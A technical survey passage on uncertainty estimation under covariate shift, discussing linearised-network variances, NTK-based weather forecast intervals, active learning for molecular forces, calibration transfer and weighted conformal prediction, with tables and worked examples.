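A direct test of epistemic uncertainty is to remove a known class from the training data and check whether the network is uncertain about it. Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, did this with MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They randomly split each dataset's ten classes into two groups and trained a network to tell the groups apart. They left one class, such as bags, out of training and gave another, such as trousers, random labels.

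This is a covariate shift, because a bag still belongs to one of the two groups. But the grouping is arbitrary, so the network can't learn from the training data which group that is, and it should be uncertain about every bag.

Nodet and George linearised the trained network and computed two variances. The first measures how much a prediction would change if the training labels had different random noise, assuming the noise is the same size for every input. The second allows the noise to vary between inputs and uses the error the model would make on each training example if trained without it. The table gives the AUROC for picking out each class, averaged over five runs.

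| | Missing class, Fashion-MNIST | Missing class, MNIST | Noisy class, Fashion-MNIST | Noisy class, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First variance | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Second variance | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Second divided by first | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The ratio of the two variances identified the noisy class almost perfectly. Detection of the missing class was only moderate, and on Fashion-MNIST it varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The test did not include an ensemble or a plain confidence score for comparison.

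The formulas suggest one reason for the weak result. With noise variance 1, a weight direction with curvature $\gamma$ contributes in proportion to

$$\frac1{\gamma+\lambda}\ \text{ in linearised Laplace},\qquad \frac{\gamma}{(\gamma+\lambda)^2}\ \text{ in the first variance}.$$

In a direction that the training data don't constrain, $\gamma=0$. Laplace gives the prior variance there, while Nodet and George's first and second variances are both zero, because the weight penalty would set the component in that direction to zero whatever the labels were. Their estimators therefore leave out the directions most likely to matter for a group that the network has never seen. In the straight-line model with one observation at $x=1$, for example, the first variance is 2.6 at $x=3$, where linearised Laplace gives 7.2.

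A further test measured how well uncertainty identified wrong predictions on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. For a convolutional network, an ensemble of ten scored an AUROC of 0.88. The first variance scored 0.85 with all layers and 0.67 with the last layer alone, and the second scored 0.86 with all layers and 0.82 with the last layer alone. Using only the last layer again lowered the scores. The full versions took minutes to compute, compared with hours to train the ensemble.

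### Extreme weather

*Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Extreme Weather Forecasting via Empirical Neural Tangent Kernels* (Miñoza, Laylo and Ibañez, 2026) adds uncertainty estimates to four existing weather models. The models were trained on data from before 2021 and tested from 100 starting dates shortly before floods, storms and other disasters in 2021. Since the physics stays the same, this is close to a pure covariate shift. The method treats the last-layer features as the tangent kernel, computes a Gaussian process variance, and rescales it until 90 per cent of the true values fall inside the 90 per cent intervals.

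The competing method was split conformal prediction, which sets aside labelled examples, finds the error that the model does not exceed on 90 per cent of them, and uses that error as the half-width of every interval. If new examples come from the same distribution as those set aside, on average at least 90 per cent of the intervals will contain the true value, however bad the model is.

Miñoza and colleagues report intervals 31 to 37 per cent narrower than the conformal ones for temperature and pressure forecasts by two of the models. Some of the difference arises because the conformal intervals were too wide on the few test dates available. For one model's one-day temperature forecasts, they contained every true value. The version of the method with the narrowest intervals adapted little, giving almost the same width to every forecast. The other version varied its widths more, but its intervals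 for one-day temperature forecasts from AIFS, the European weather centre's model, were only 26 per cent narrower than the conformal ones, compared with 31 per cent for the first version.

Both methods used disaster dates from 2021 to set the width of their intervals, so correct coverage on other such dates does not show that the intervals would be correct under a shift the user has not yet seen. A better test is whether the variance was larger when the forecast was worse. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error was between 0.25 and 0.33 for AIFS and weaker for the other three models.

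The two approaches are also easy to combine. Dividing each conformal error by the model's standard deviation before taking the 90th percentile gives intervals that adapt to the input and keep the coverage guarantee.

### Forces between atoms

Chemists use neural networks to predict the forces in a molecule because computing them from quantum mechanics takes far longer. In *AdaptNTK*, Ananth and Yue (2026) compute the usual linearised variance for such a network, using the Jacobian of the predicted energy with respect to all the weights. To save memory, they first randomly project the Jacobian onto as few as 128 dimensions.

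On four small molecules, the rank correlation between uncertainty and force error was 0.68, compared with 0.64 for an ensemble of three networks, 0.46 for SWAG and 0.35 for dropout. The test configurations came from the same simulations as the training data, so there was little or no shift.

A harder test used chemical reactions, in which the rare configurations near a transition matter most. The program started with few labelled configurations and repeatedly chose new ones to label. With linearised Laplace it can revise its uncertainty after each choice without knowing the label, because the variance depends only on the inputs:

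$$V_{\text{new}}(x)=V(x)-\frac{C(x,x')^2}{V(x')+\sigma^2},$$

where $x'$ is the chosen input and $C$ the posterior covariance. In the straight-line model, choosing $x'=3$ lowers the variance at $x=2$ from 2.8 to 0.44, so the program will look elsewhere for its next example.

With 1,000 labels, the force error was about 1.2 kilocalories per mole per ångström, compared with about 3 without the revisions and about 4 when an ensemble chose the examples. Most of the advantage therefore came from avoiding near-duplicates, which a fixed ensemble score cannot do. Ananth and Yue did not include other methods designed to choose diverse examples. The whole cycle took 2,423 seconds, compared with 6,225 for the ensemble. The results show that the variance helps to choose useful data, but they do not show whether its size matched the errors near a transition.

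### Recalibration with unlabelled target inputs

A user who has unlabelled inputs from the new domain can correct the confidence directly. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, work out when a correction is necessary. Calibration carries over from the old domain to the new one if and only if, at each confidence level, the inputs the classifier assigns that confidence have the same average true probability in both domains.

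Suppose a classifier assigns 80 per cent confidence to a group of inputs. Half are easy, and it has a 95 per cent chance of predicting each correctly. The other half are hard, and the chance is 65 per cent. The classifier is well calibrated because its average accuracy on the group is 80 per cent. If nine in ten such inputs are hard in the new domain, accuracy falls to 68 per cent and the classifier is overconfident by 12 points, although $p(y\mid x)$ has not changed for any input. If the shift only replaces some hard inputs with equally hard ones, the classifier stays calibrated.

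Importance weighting corrects this by giving each labelled example the weight

$$r(x)=\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}.$$

Easy examples get a weight of $0.1/0.5=0.2$ and hard ones $0.9/0.5=1.8$, which gives the correct weighted accuracy of 68 per cent. Users can then fit a temperature to the weighted examples. The correction needs the right ratio, which users have to estimate from the two sets of inputs. Dong and colleagues point out that the correction becomes unstable when some ratios are very large, because a few labelled examples then determine the result.

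To avoid the ratio, the paper's own method trains a second classifier head on the labelled data to estimate $p(y\mid x)$. It averages the head's estimates over inputs with similar confidence in each domain and adds the gap between the two averages to the training loss. In the example above, a good second head would reveal the 12-point gap without any weights.

Dong and colleagues say the method can handle unbounded density ratios. The loss stays finite then, but it is reliable only if the second head is accurate, and that head's training labels all come from the old domain. If the new domain contains inputs unlike any in training, the head has to extrapolate, and the loss can be zero while the confidence is wrong. Their error bound for the loss has no term for this head's mistakes.

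### Weighted conformal prediction and the need for overlap

Weighted conformal prediction restores the coverage guarantee under covariate shift. Let $e_i$ be the errors on the labelled examples set aside and $r_i$ their density ratios. For a new input $x_*$, the half-width of a 90 per cent interval is the smallest $q$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,e_i\le q}r_i}{\sum_ir_i+r(x_*)}\ \ge\ 0.9.$$

With the exact ratios, at least 90 per cent of the intervals contain the truth on average over the new domain. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or the prior is wrong, provided that $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same and every possible new input has some chance of occurring in the old domain. It applies only to the average, so the intervals could miss the truth for most patients with a rare condition while overall coverage stays at 90 per cent.

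The term $r(x_*)$ in the denominator guards against poor overlap by making the interval infinite when the new input's ratio is more than a tenth of the total, since no finite $q$ then satisfies the condition. Suppose there are 1,000 labelled examples, the old inputs are standard normal and the new ones have a mean of $\mu$ instead of zero. The ratio is then $r(x)=e^{\mu x-\mu^2/2}$. The usual measure of how many unweighted examples the weighted set is equivalent to, $1{,}000/\mathbb E[r^2]$, equals $1{,}000\,e^{-\mu^2}$. The last column assumes that the weights add up to their expected total of 1,000.

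| Shift $\mu$, in standard deviations | Effective number of examples | New inputs with an infinite interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 779 | Almost none |
| 1 | 368 | Almost none |
| 2 | 18 | About 9% |
| 3 | Fewer than 1 | About half |

Small shifts in many features add up. Moving 20 independent features by half a standard deviation each reduces the effective number of examples from 1,000 to seven, the same as moving one feature by 2.2 standard deviations. An image has thousands of pixels, and a simple classifier can often tell two hospitals' scans apart with near certainty, so the ratios are close to zero for nearly all the old scans. Users can instead estimate the ratios from a few learned features, but the guarantee then assumes that the relation between those features and the label has not changed.

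For an input unlike any in the old domain, weighted conformal prediction gives an infinite interval, which is correct but useless. Linearised Laplace gives a finite interval, but its width depends mainly on the prior precision and it has no coverage guarantee.
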